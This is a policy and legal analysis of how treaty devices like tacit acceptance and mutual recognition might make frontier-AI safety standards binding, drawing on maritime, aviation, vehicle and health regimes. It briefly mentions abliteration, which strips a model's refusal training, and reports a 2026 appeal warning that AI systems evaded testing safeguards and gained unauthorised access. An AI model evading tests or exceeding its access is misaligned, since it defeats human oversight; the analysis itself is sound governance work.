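# Tacit Acceptance and Mutual Recognition as Routes to Binding International AI Safety Standards

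## How an international standard becomes binding, and where AI stands

Governments use two legal devices, tacit acceptance and mutual recognition, to turn technical safety standards into working international law. Under tacit acceptance, a new rule takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first. Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's test results and approvals instead of repeating the checks. Governments have relied on one or both for decades in shipping, aviation and road vehicles, because ships, aircraft and car parts cross borders and the engineering behind them keeps changing. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also crosses borders and keeps changing, and a growing number of governments want common safety standards for it. To judge whether either device could work for such standards, one first has to know how a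 state comes to owe legal duties to other states.

### How a state takes on a legal duty

The world has no legislature, so a rule of international law generally binds a state only if that state has consented to it. The few exceptions include long-established custom and certain decisions of the UN Security Council. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the ground rules for consent, a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state agrees. A country that is home to a leading AI developer can therefore decline to join an AI treaty and have no obligations under it.

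States usually consent to a treaty in two steps. First, diplomats negotiate a text, and a minister or ambassador signs it. For most major treaties, signature does not yet bind the state to the rules. It signals an intention to join and obliges the state only not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then ratifies the treaty by completing whatever approval its own constitution requires and giving a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A British government must lay the treaty before Parliament, where the House of Commons can hold up ratification. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it, and it binds only the states that have done so. This can be slow. The UN Convention on the Law of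 the Sea opened for signature in 1982 and entered into force in 1994, without the United States.

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment to a treaty binds only the parties that agree to it, and a state that does nothing stays under the old text. This is called explicit acceptance, or opt-in adoption. It protects sovereignty but works poorly for technical rules, because a government with no objection to a new fire-safety rule may still take ten years to accept it. Meanwhile, both versions of the rule are in force.

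A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state. For instance, a state might join an AI treaty but reserve the right to keep inspectors away from military models. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations bring in states that would otherwise stay out, but they make members' duties less uniform.

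Even a treaty ratified without reservations generally binds states, not the companies that build most AI models. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic rights or duties until Parliament legislates. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. American courts apply some treaties directly, but others need an act of Congress first. If a treaty required its parties to ensure that developers test every frontier model before release, a party that passed no such law would breach its obligation to the other parties and could not use its domestic law as an excuse. Its AI companies could meanwhile release untested models without breaking any law.

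### Standard, declaration, treaty rule

Much confusion about AI agreements comes from loose use of the word "standard", which can refer to a technical standard, a political declaration or a treaty rule. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to make, test or manage something. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies follow it by choice, or because a customer's contract or a national law requires it. A political declaration announces leaders' shared intentions. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, but it breaks no law. A treaty rule is a legal duty that the other parties can hold a state to.

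The same sentence has a different legal effect in each of these forms. "Test each model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon" is guidance in a technical standard, a promise in a declaration and an obligation in a treaty that has entered into force. States often make a technical standard compulsory by referring to it in a treaty, and in aviation the word "standard" itself means a rule that states adopt under a treaty. A good technical document is therefore worth having even while it binds nobody, because states can later use legal devices to make its content binding.

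Under tacit acceptance, a state that stays silent about a new rule is treated as accepting it. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea works this way. Its member states revise the technical rules through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. When they adopt a new rule on fire detection, for example, they set a date, and the rule takes effect unless enough states object before then. No parliament has to ratify it, because each state consented to this procedure when it joined the treaty. Surveyors check that the ships it covers comply before renewing the safety certificates that show they meet the convention.

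Mutual recognition addresses a different problem, repeated testing. Many car headlamps carry a capital E in a circle with a number that identifies the country whose authority approved the design, such as 1 for Germany or 4 for the Netherlands. Under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicles and their parts, other participating countries that apply the same regulation accept that approval, so the manufacturer does not have to pay for a new test in each market. This requires a common regulation to test against and trust in the foreign authority that did the testing, both of which were hard to establish even for headlamps.

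### Why one country's model concerns the others

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models, and people almost everywhere use them. Access usually runs over the internet, so a model can reach users in a hundred countries on the day of its release without a border check. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and a regulator in the developer's home country cannot recall the copies. One alteration, called abliteration, removes a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

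A government with no frontier developer of its own might still want a say in how other countries test theirs, because attackers can use a foreign model as readily as a domestic one. A cyberattack in November 2026 on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, illustrates the concern. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, thought the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Investigators were still at work, however, and the government named neither a model nor a culprit, so the case proves little about where the risk came from.

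### What governments have agreed so far

The autumn of 2026 brought a run of international statements on the subject. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three demands:

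1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

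The signatories use the word "mandatory" in their demand on companies, but a company can make a test mandatory only for itself. Making it mandatory for rivals requires national law. Their demand on UN members comes closest to a binding standard, but they ask states only to "explore" the idea.

The President of the Republic of Finland's launch notice in Finnish, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined the appeal by publication. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries plus the Commission. At its launch, the appeal lacked the United States and China, whose companies lead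 the field, as well as Britain, France, Japan and India. It remains open for endorsement.

Later the same week Singapore went further and proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development and instead wanted institutions that can set safeguards and standards, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and creates a standing institution, leaving the detail to later agreements. The best-known example is the UN's climate convention. Singapore's convention is still a proposal, and would become binding if states negotiated and ratified it.

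The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered some fifty leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The published lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted that day, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

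The texts also differ. The Dutch copy and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the matters that need urgent results. The Canadian copy does not contain the word, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft. In a treaty on AI testing, states would argue over that word for weeks, and a depositary would hold the one authentic text.

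Signatories made three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to set up a public repository. They also saw a role for NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI, in making results easier to compare. Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers undertook to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They would also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that gives them wide discretion. The third covers information sharing, incident reporting, early warning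 and safe channels for whistleblowers.

In the second commitment, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards. However, "competent national authorities" establish or recognise these standards, so each country keeps its own, and companies in a country without any have nothing to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories also did not agree on shared limits for risk. The complaint is fair as a description of the legal position, but the signatories have at least promised to work on comparable test results, which mutual recognition would need. Major governments and companies were again absent. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

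Britain hopes to bring in the missing powers through the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In September, Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) described the pitch as Britain acting as an honest broker. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office set out the plan's four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute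 is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Few would object to the guardrails themselves, but the plan faces political and legal obstacles. Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House commentary *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the US and China on board. The Greek news site ENIKOS, summarising a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), also cites pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The G20 works by consensus and has no power to make law, so a Compact in the usual G20 form would be another non-binding declaration. Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Even if the G20 did produce something binding,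 Britain would probably still need to pass legislation before the new duties applied to companies.

As of early December 2026, there is no binding international safety standard for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty but contains no such standard, and the White House Accord of September consists of voluntary commitments. The Red Lines campaign had urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement on unacceptable AI risks by the end of 2026, but they have not yet done so.

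What governments do have is a fair amount of agreement on what a standard should cover, and no procedure for making it law or keeping it current. Tacit acceptance and mutual recognition are procedures of that kind. The question is whether either of them, or the two together, could turn AI safety standards into rules that states accept and developers follow. Five tests bear on the answer:

- Uptake: do states accept rules that arrive this way, and do they then carry them out?
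- Holdouts: what happens when a powerful state stays outside, objects to a rule or blocks its adoption?
- Speed: can states revise the rules fast enough to keep up with the models?
- Capture: do the companies under the rules end up shaping them, or the checks on them, to suit themselves?
- Comparability: can one country's safety test of an AI model stand in for another's?

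## How opt-out adoption works

Under every treaty that uses tacit acceptance, the process starts with a vote in a committee or council, followed by a notice to all parties with a deadline for objections. If objections don't block the rule by the deadline, it can bind even governments that voted against it or missed the meeting. The treaties differ on who votes, how long parties have to object, how many objections block a rule, and what a state gains by objecting alone. A government that opposes a rule may therefore have close to a veto under one treaty but no way to stop the rule under another.

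### Ships

The current version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) dates from 1974. Governments added tacit acceptance to it after amendments to the 1960 version had not received enough acceptances. The procedure is in Article VIII, which i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* reproduces in full.

Any party to SOLAS can propose an amendment. The secretary-general of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it, and every party may take part, whether or not it belongs to the IMO. Adoption needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, counts more than 167 parties, which together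 hold 99 per cent of the world's tonnage. If there were 168 parties and only the minimum of 56 attended and voted, 38 governments could adopt an amendment for all 168.

The second stage guards against that. Once the secretary-general has sent out the adopted text, the parties have two years to object. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but never less than one year. Either of two groups can stop the rule within that time:

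- more than one-third of the parties (57 out of 168), or
- parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to the states that would have to apply the rule to the most ships. It counts ships by flag rather than by owner, which makes a few registries very powerful. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block a rule that every other government wanted.

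If neither group forms, the rule counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later. It then binds every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections. Before the rule enters into force, a party that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or for longer if the committee agreed to that when it adopted the rule.

Under SOLAS, silence counts as consent only for amendments to the technical annex, excluding Chapter I, which deals with surveys and certificates. Changes to Chapter I or to the treaty's articles need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept. A government therefore cannot become bound by new rules on inspection or on how amendments pass merely by failing to object. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, new rules on a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction starts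 on or after the date the amendment enters into force. Sparing owners from rebuilding existing ships probably prevents many objections.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure in Article 16, which South Africa attached as a schedule to its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*. The parties again adopt amendments by two-thirds of those present and voting. The objection period can be as short as ten months, and objections from one-third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage, block an amendment. Amendments enter into force six months after acceptance, so a new rule takes effect at least 16 months after adoption. BIMCO, a large association of shipowners and other shipping companies, gives the same figure in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). The rule requiring ships to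 report their fuel consumption took about that long. The IMO's environment committee adopted it in October 2016, in a resolution that set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date, and it was in force by March 2018.

MARPOL also allows explicit acceptance in two ways. When the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide that the amendment needs formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for half of world tonnage. Any party can also give notice, before an amendment to an annex enters into force, that the amendment will bind it only after it gives express approval. The committee hardly ever uses the first option. According to BIMCO, tacit acceptance has been the norm for fifty years, and an October 2025 proposal to use explicit acceptance for shipping's disputed climate rules never came to a vote.

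### A lost-container rule, from vote to force

Container ships sometimes lose part of their cargo overboard, and a floating steel box is a danger to smaller vessels. In 2024 the Maritime Safety Committee amended SOLAS so that a ship's master must report lost containers without delay to nearby ships, to the nearest coastal state and to the flag state, the state where the ship is registered. The flag state passes the report to the IMO. A master who sights containers adrift must warn nearby ships and the coastal state. The rule went through Article VIII on these dates:

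1. **By November 2023**, every party had the draft, because the text must circulate at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. **In May 2024** the committee adopted the amendment and chose 1 July 2025 as the acceptance date. That gave governments about 13 months to object, where the default is two years.
3. **On 1 July 2025** the objection period ended without a blocking group, and the amendment counted as accepted.
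4. **On 1 January 2026** it entered into force. Until that day, any party could still have exempted itself for up to a year.

The process took about 19 months from the vote, and a government that was content with the rule never had to reply to the IMO. An amendment that the committee adopted on 20 May 2004 entered into force on 1 July 2006, more than 25 months later, according to i-law. The difference comes mostly from the acceptance date, which the committee sets case by case.

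The committee uses standard wording in its resolutions. One on life-saving equipment, published by the UK government (2020), set 1 July 2015 as the acceptance date and restated both blocking tests. According to the treaty-database entry *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978*, no party objected to a MARPOL change to the criteria for identifying harmful packaged goods. The change counted as accepted on 1 September 2015 and entered into force six months later.

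Entry into force creates obligations between governments. Under Article I of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974), they promise to pass whatever laws and regulations are needed to give the treaty, including its annex, full effect. From January 2026, a flag state without a national rule on lost containers was therefore in breach, unless it had opted out or taken the one-year exemption.

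### Aircraft

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In Article 37 the parties agree to seek the highest practicable uniformity in their rules and give ICAO the task of adopting standards. The article lists subjects for these standards, including airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and accident investigation, and also allows standards on other matters affecting the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. Under Article 54, ICAO's Council adopts the standards and places them in annexes to the treaty.

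The Council is much smaller than the IMO's committees. The Assembly of all 193 member states elects its 36 members every three years. Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council at a meeting called for the purpose, so 24 governments can adopt a standard for the other 169. The standard takes effect within three months of being sent to the member states, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of them register disapproval. That takes 97 states, so disapproval is hardly a practical way to stop a standard.

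Article 38 makes this tolerable. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard in every respect, or considers it necessary to keep a different rule of its own, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. If the Council has amended a standard and the state is not going to change its own rules to match, it has sixty days from adoption to give notice or explain what it proposes to do. The Council then informs all other states. The state itself judges whether the difference is necessary, and nobody has to approve it. The main exception is over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply under Article 12 and no state can substitute its own.

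By contrast, changing the convention's articles takes a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states, and the change binds only those that ratify. In 1990 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 33 seats to 36. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) still listed that change as not yet in force, and states did not complete the ratifications until 2002, twelve years after the vote.

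### Vehicles

The 1958 agreement on vehicles and their parts, which is behind the E mark on headlamps, has strict voting rules. Its third revision entered into force on 14 September 2017 (GlobalAutoRegs). Under the consolidated text (United Nations, 2016), a committee of all the parties votes on new regulations, and at least half of the parties must be present. A new regulation needs the support of four-fifths of those present and voting. It then fails if more than one-fifth of all parties notify their disagreement within six months.

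Blocking a rule used to require a larger share of the parties, more than one-third in the earlier version that the United Nations (1994) circulated. The European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'* notes that the majority for adoption rose from two-thirds to four-fifths. Both changes favour a dissatisfied minority. Governments may have wanted to reassure countries considering joining, since the new preamble gives a larger membership as one of its aims. The European Union has gained most from the stricter adoption rule, because it can cast the votes of its 27 members in a body of around sixty parties and defeat any regulation by voting against it as a bloc.

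The agreement treats a new regulation differently from an amendment to an existing one. A party that gives notice that it disagrees with a new regulation, or does not intend to apply it, is not bound by it. A country can also join the agreement and declare that it will apply none of the existing regulations.

The rules for amendments are stricter. Only parties already applying the regulation can vote, and blocking the change again requires objections from more than one-fifth of them. Otherwise, the amendment binds all of them, including those that objected. A government unwilling to accept a new limit on headlamp glare would have to stop applying the entire headlamp regulation, after giving one year's notice. During that year, it would still have to accept foreign approvals under the version it was applying when it gave notice.

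Tacit acceptance can also require unanimity. The parties can amend the text of the agreement itself without ratification, but a single objection within nine months blocks the amendment. The 2017 revision passed under a similar rule, with a six-month period for objections, and no party objected.

### Health

The World Health Organization's constitution goes furthest towards letting each state decide for itself. Article 21 lets the Health Assembly, in which all members sit, adopt regulations, but only on five subjects, such as quarantine requirements and the safety of medicines in international trade. The Assembly can adopt them by a simple majority, although it prefers consensus. Under Article 22 (English text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), regulations come into force after due notice for all members except those that reject them or enter reservations in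 time. A regulation still takes effect for the remaining members, however many reject it.

The best-known product of this power is the International Health Regulations, which require 196 parties to report dangerous outbreaks and limit what they may do at their borders. Amendments used to enter into force after two years, and parties had 18 months to reject them. In May 2022 the Assembly adopted an amendment to Article 59 that shortened these periods to 12 and 10 months.

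The amendment that shortened the periods for rejection and entry into force was itself subject to the old ones. States had until 1 December 2023 to reject it (Government of Canada, 2024), and it entered into force on 31 May 2024. A day later the Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025 under the shorter periods. A few states had rejected those periods, however, so the old ones still applied to them. They had until 19 March 2026 to reject the larger set (WHO, 2024), and it would enter into force for them only on 19 September 2026. As a result, the parties were working under two versions of the treaty for a year.

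### The thresholds side by side

| Procedure | Who adopts | Majority | Time to object | What blocks the rule for everyone | What a lone objector escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS annex, except Chapter I | Maritime Safety Committee, open to all parties | Two-thirds of those present and voting, with a third of all parties present | Two years by default, at least one | More than a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | The amendment |
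| MARPOL annexes, by the usual route | Marine Environment Protection Committee, with all parties entitled to vote | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | At least ten months | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | The amendment |
| Chicago Convention annexes | ICAO Council, 36 states | Two-thirds of the Council | Three months, or longer if the Council so decides | Disapproval by a majority of member states | Nothing by disapproving; it must notify a difference |
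| 1958 vehicle agreement, new regulation | Committee of all parties | Four-fifths of those present and voting | Six months | More than a fifth of parties | The whole regulation |
| 1958 vehicle agreement, amendment | Parties that apply the regulation | Four-fifths of those present and voting | Six months | More than a fifth of those parties | Nothing, unless it gives up the regulation |
| International Health Regulations, amendment | World Health Assembly | Simple majority | Ten months; 18 for states that rejected the 2022 change | Nothing | The amendment, or the part it reserves against |

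### Blocking, opting out and filing a difference

A state's "right to object" under these treaties can mean at least three different things, though people who hold the treaties up as models often treat it as one. Suppose an AI treaty body adopted a rule requiring developers to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and one government disliked the rule.

Blocking would stop the rule for everybody. To do this, the government would need enough allies to reach the treaty's threshold, and all of them would have to object before the deadline. Late objections would have no effect, however many there were.

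A government that opted out would be exempt, but the rule would still enter into force among the others, and they could respond. Under SOLAS, parties that accept an amendment need not recognise an objecting state's ship certificates on the matters it covers. They must still recognise the certificates of a state that has only taken the temporary exemption, so a government that just needs more time has good reason to choose the exemption. Under MARPOL, the other parties treat an objector as a non-party for that amendment only, and they must treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than their own. The objecting state therefore has no duty to enforce the rule, but its ships may still have to meet it in other countries' ports.

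A government that filed a difference would stay in the system, and the rule would remain in force. The government would tell the treaty body exactly how its practice departed from the standard, perhaps because its developers ran the test after release. Aviation works this way, and a state can file a difference at any time, even years later and on a standard it voted for. The state must disclose the difference, and other states can sometimes exclude its aircraft. An aircraft that fell short of the international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a list of its shortfalls with its certificate, and under Article 40 it may fly internationally only with the permission of the states whose territory it enters.

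A state's objection can therefore have very different effects. Under SOLAS, it counts towards a block and, if the block fails, serves as an opt-out. Under the vehicle agreement, an objection to an amendment counts towards a block but has no other effect. An objection sent to the WHO is only an opt-out. A disapproval sent to ICAO counts towards a majority that is very unlikely to form, and a state that wants to keep its own rule must also file a difference. Drafters who propose an AI treaty "on the SOLAS model" or "on the ICAO model" are choosing among these effects and should specify which they mean.

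A state can use these options only if someone in a ministry reads the notice. Abashidze reports the criticism that governments with small administrations struggle to monitor every amendment and may miss the deadline for objecting to one they oppose. This criticism is part of a wider dispute about whether it is legitimate to bind states by their silence. A state that no longer wants to be part of the treaty at all can withdraw, usually on a year's notice. The United States gave the WHO notice in January 2025, and its membership ended on 22 January 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*.

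### Adjustments nobody can opt out of

Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, can tighten the reduction schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an adjustment. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after the treaty's depositary circulates the decision. There is no objection period and no right to reject, so a party can avoid the adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

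On joining, each state agreed that later decisions of this kind would bind it whether or not it supported them. This differs from tacit acceptance because a state's silence plays no part. The double majority makes this commitment easier to accept, since neither rich nor poor countries can impose a schedule on the other group. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, without needing a vote.

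The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use this power to tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, but not to add new ones. In September 2007 they used it to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. The final date for developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment, and the new schedule bound all parties by May 2008. To control a different family, the HFCs, they had to amend the treaty. They adopted that amendment in Kigali in October 2016. It entered into force in 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

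## How mutual recognition works

A common rule sets the requirements for a ship, an aircraft or a car, and mutual recognition determines whose check against that rule counts. By default, the importing state does its own checking, which world trade rules generally allow if the state treats foreign goods no worse than domestic ones. Under mutual recognition, the importing state, often called the host, leaves some of the checking to the home state, where the product comes from.

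Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of regulatory authority from the host state to the home state, and stress that it is always conditional. Officials have to decide which differences between two national systems they can accept, which is usually contentious. Nicolaidis and Shaffer also point out that states recognise a great deal without negotiating. A country that imports computer chips, for example, usually accepts without a thought that the factory operated under foreign environmental law. States use formal agreements when the host worries about the product itself.

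### Four things a state can recognise

The table runs from the smallest concession to the largest.

| What the host accepts | Whose rules the product must meet | Working example | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result | The host's | Reports from accredited laboratories | A foreign laboratory's report on whether a model helps users make a biological weapon |
| The competence of a foreign testing body | The host's | EU-US agreement on telecoms equipment | A foreign body certifying models against the host's own law |
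| A finished approval | A rule both states apply | 1958 vehicle agreement | A foreign certificate that a model meets a shared standard |
| Another state's whole body of rules | The home state's | Australia and New Zealand | A foreign AI law standing in for the host's |

Accepting a foreign laboratory's test result commits the host to very little. The laboratory might report how hot a kettle's handle gets, but the host's officials decide whether that is too hot. They still need a reason to trust the measurement, so a specialist accreditation body examines laboratories and vouches for their competence. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD study by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), describes a network of 90 accreditation bodies from 87 countries, which admits new members after strict checks and peer review. The network is voluntary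 and creates no duties for governments, although many regulators accept reports from laboratories its members have accredited.

Diplomats usually use "mutual recognition agreement" to mean an agreement about the competence of testing bodies. For example, a laboratory in Munich can test a German radio against American rules and issue a certificate that the American regulator accepts, and a laboratory in Chicago can do the same with European rules. Neither government changes its rules or concedes that the other's are as good. Correia de Brito and colleagues found more than 130 agreements of this kind, some standalone and others part of trade deals, most often covering telecoms equipment, electronics and drug manufacturing.

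A host authority that accepts a foreign authority's finished approval adopts its verdict as well as its measurements. This usually makes sense only if both authorities apply the same rule.

Recognising a whole body of rules goes further, because the product does not have to meet the host's own requirements. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) describes the financial version, in which each regulator treats the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own, and foreign firms can do business without meeting all the local requirements. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples worldwide. One is the European Union, which has a court to settle disputes and sets common safety objectives for many products. The other is the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, under which a product lawfully sold in one country can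 be sold in the other even where their rules differ.

Even Australia and New Zealand, with similar laws and a long history of economic integration, exempt some things from mutual recognition. The OECD study reports eleven permanent exemptions. Those for medicines, hazardous substances, gas appliances and road vehicles began as special, temporary exemptions and became permanent in 2010. Either country can also suspend recognition for a particular product, and ministers must then decide whether a common standard should apply.

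### Common ground and a way out

A government will normally accept a foreign check only if it expects the check to protect its own people about as well as a domestic one would. It can expect this if both countries apply the same standard, or if it has examined the other country's different system and found the results equivalent. An agreement to accept foreign testing bodies requires less, because the accepting country's own rules still apply, but that country must trust the foreign bodies to apply them properly.

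Verdier argues that in finance, recognition between two countries works best where both have developed markets, similar regulatory aims and similar resources. It is less likely to work where one country is trying to raise the other's standards. The host country gives up its own check because it relies on what the other regulator already does, so a lax regulator has to improve before it can join the arrangement.

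TACD, an alliance of American and European consumer organisations, objected to the whole approach in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). It argued that looser oversight would make it easier for industry to evade regulation, that tying two countries' procedures together would make either one harder to improve, and that recognition should never extend to decisions to approve a product. The last objection looks too sweeping, since vehicle authorities had been recognising each other's product approvals for four decades by then. The worry about improvement has more force, because a country that tightens a shared rule on its own puts its partners' approvals in doubt.

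Every system that works also gives the host some way to refuse. Some let an inspector check whether a certificate is accurate, some let the host ban a faulty product, and some let it stop trusting a particular foreign authority. Much of designing a recognition system is deciding how easy it should be to use these refusals.

### Ships in foreign ports

Under SOLAS, each party must give another party's certificates the same force as its own. The flag state surveys the ship, often through a private classification society, and issues the certificates. At a foreign port, an inspector from the port state may come aboard, but the inspection ordinarily ends if the certificates are valid.

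The inspector can go further only with "clear grounds" for believing that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match the certificates. A badly corroded hull, a lifeboat that will not launch, or signs that the crew do not know basic safety procedures would be enough. The port state must then keep the ship from sailing until it can sail safely, and notify the flag state. If a port state unduly detains a ship, the ship is entitled to compensation for the loss.

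The port state therefore needs a reason to doubt a ship's certificates before it can examine the ship closely. This keeps trade moving, but it also makes the system depend on inspectors spotting visible defects, such as rust, from the deck. They might miss a flaw in software.

### Aircraft and the second check

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which South Africa's ICAO Assembly paper *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* quotes, sets out a general duty of recognition in aviation. When the state where an aircraft is registered certifies it as airworthy or licenses its crew, other parties must accept the certificate or licence as valid, provided the requirements behind it are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airliner flying from Nairobi to London might need a fresh inspection at each end.

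States have used the condition to refuse recognition. The United States assesses whether a foreign country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new services to American airports. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. Both go beyond the individual certificate and assess whether the issuing authority, or the airline itself, is competent.

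Article 33 covers individual visiting aircraft. It does not help a manufacturer whose foreign customer wants to register the aircraft in their own country, because that country's authority must first approve the design. It does so by issuing a type certificate, which can take years of work. To avoid repeating this work, authorities sign bilateral aviation safety agreements, such as the one between the United States and the European Union that took effect in 2011.

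Under these agreements, the authority in the manufacturer's country carries out the full certification review. The importing authority then does a lighter check, called validation, before issuing its own certificate. It relies on most of the first authority's findings and concentrates on new or unusual features, differences between the two sets of rules, and matters with a history of safety problems. For simpler design changes, validation can involve only paperwork, and for many standard parts the two sides accept each other's approvals outright. The depth of validation depends on the risk and on how far one authority trusts the other. That trust weakened after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

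Validation is a useful middle course in which the importing authority still decides whether to grant its own approval, without repeating all the tests.

### Vehicles under the 1958 agreement

Under Article 3 of the 1958 United Nations agreement behind the E mark, once one party has approved a product, the others applying the same regulation may not ask for further tests, documents, certificates or markings.

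Parties may keep their national rules. For example, a country can have its own braking standard alongside the UN one, but it must accept a UN approval under the latest version as an alternative. It cannot require imports to meet both.

The system relies on type approval, in which an authority tests a design once and the certificate covers every unit built to it. A manufacturer could submit a carefully made sample and build the rest to a lower standard, so before granting approval, the authority must satisfy itself that the factory has adequate quality controls. It also agrees a plan with the manufacturer for repeat tests at set intervals. It may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, as evidence for the initial assessment, or ask another party's authority to visit a factory abroad.

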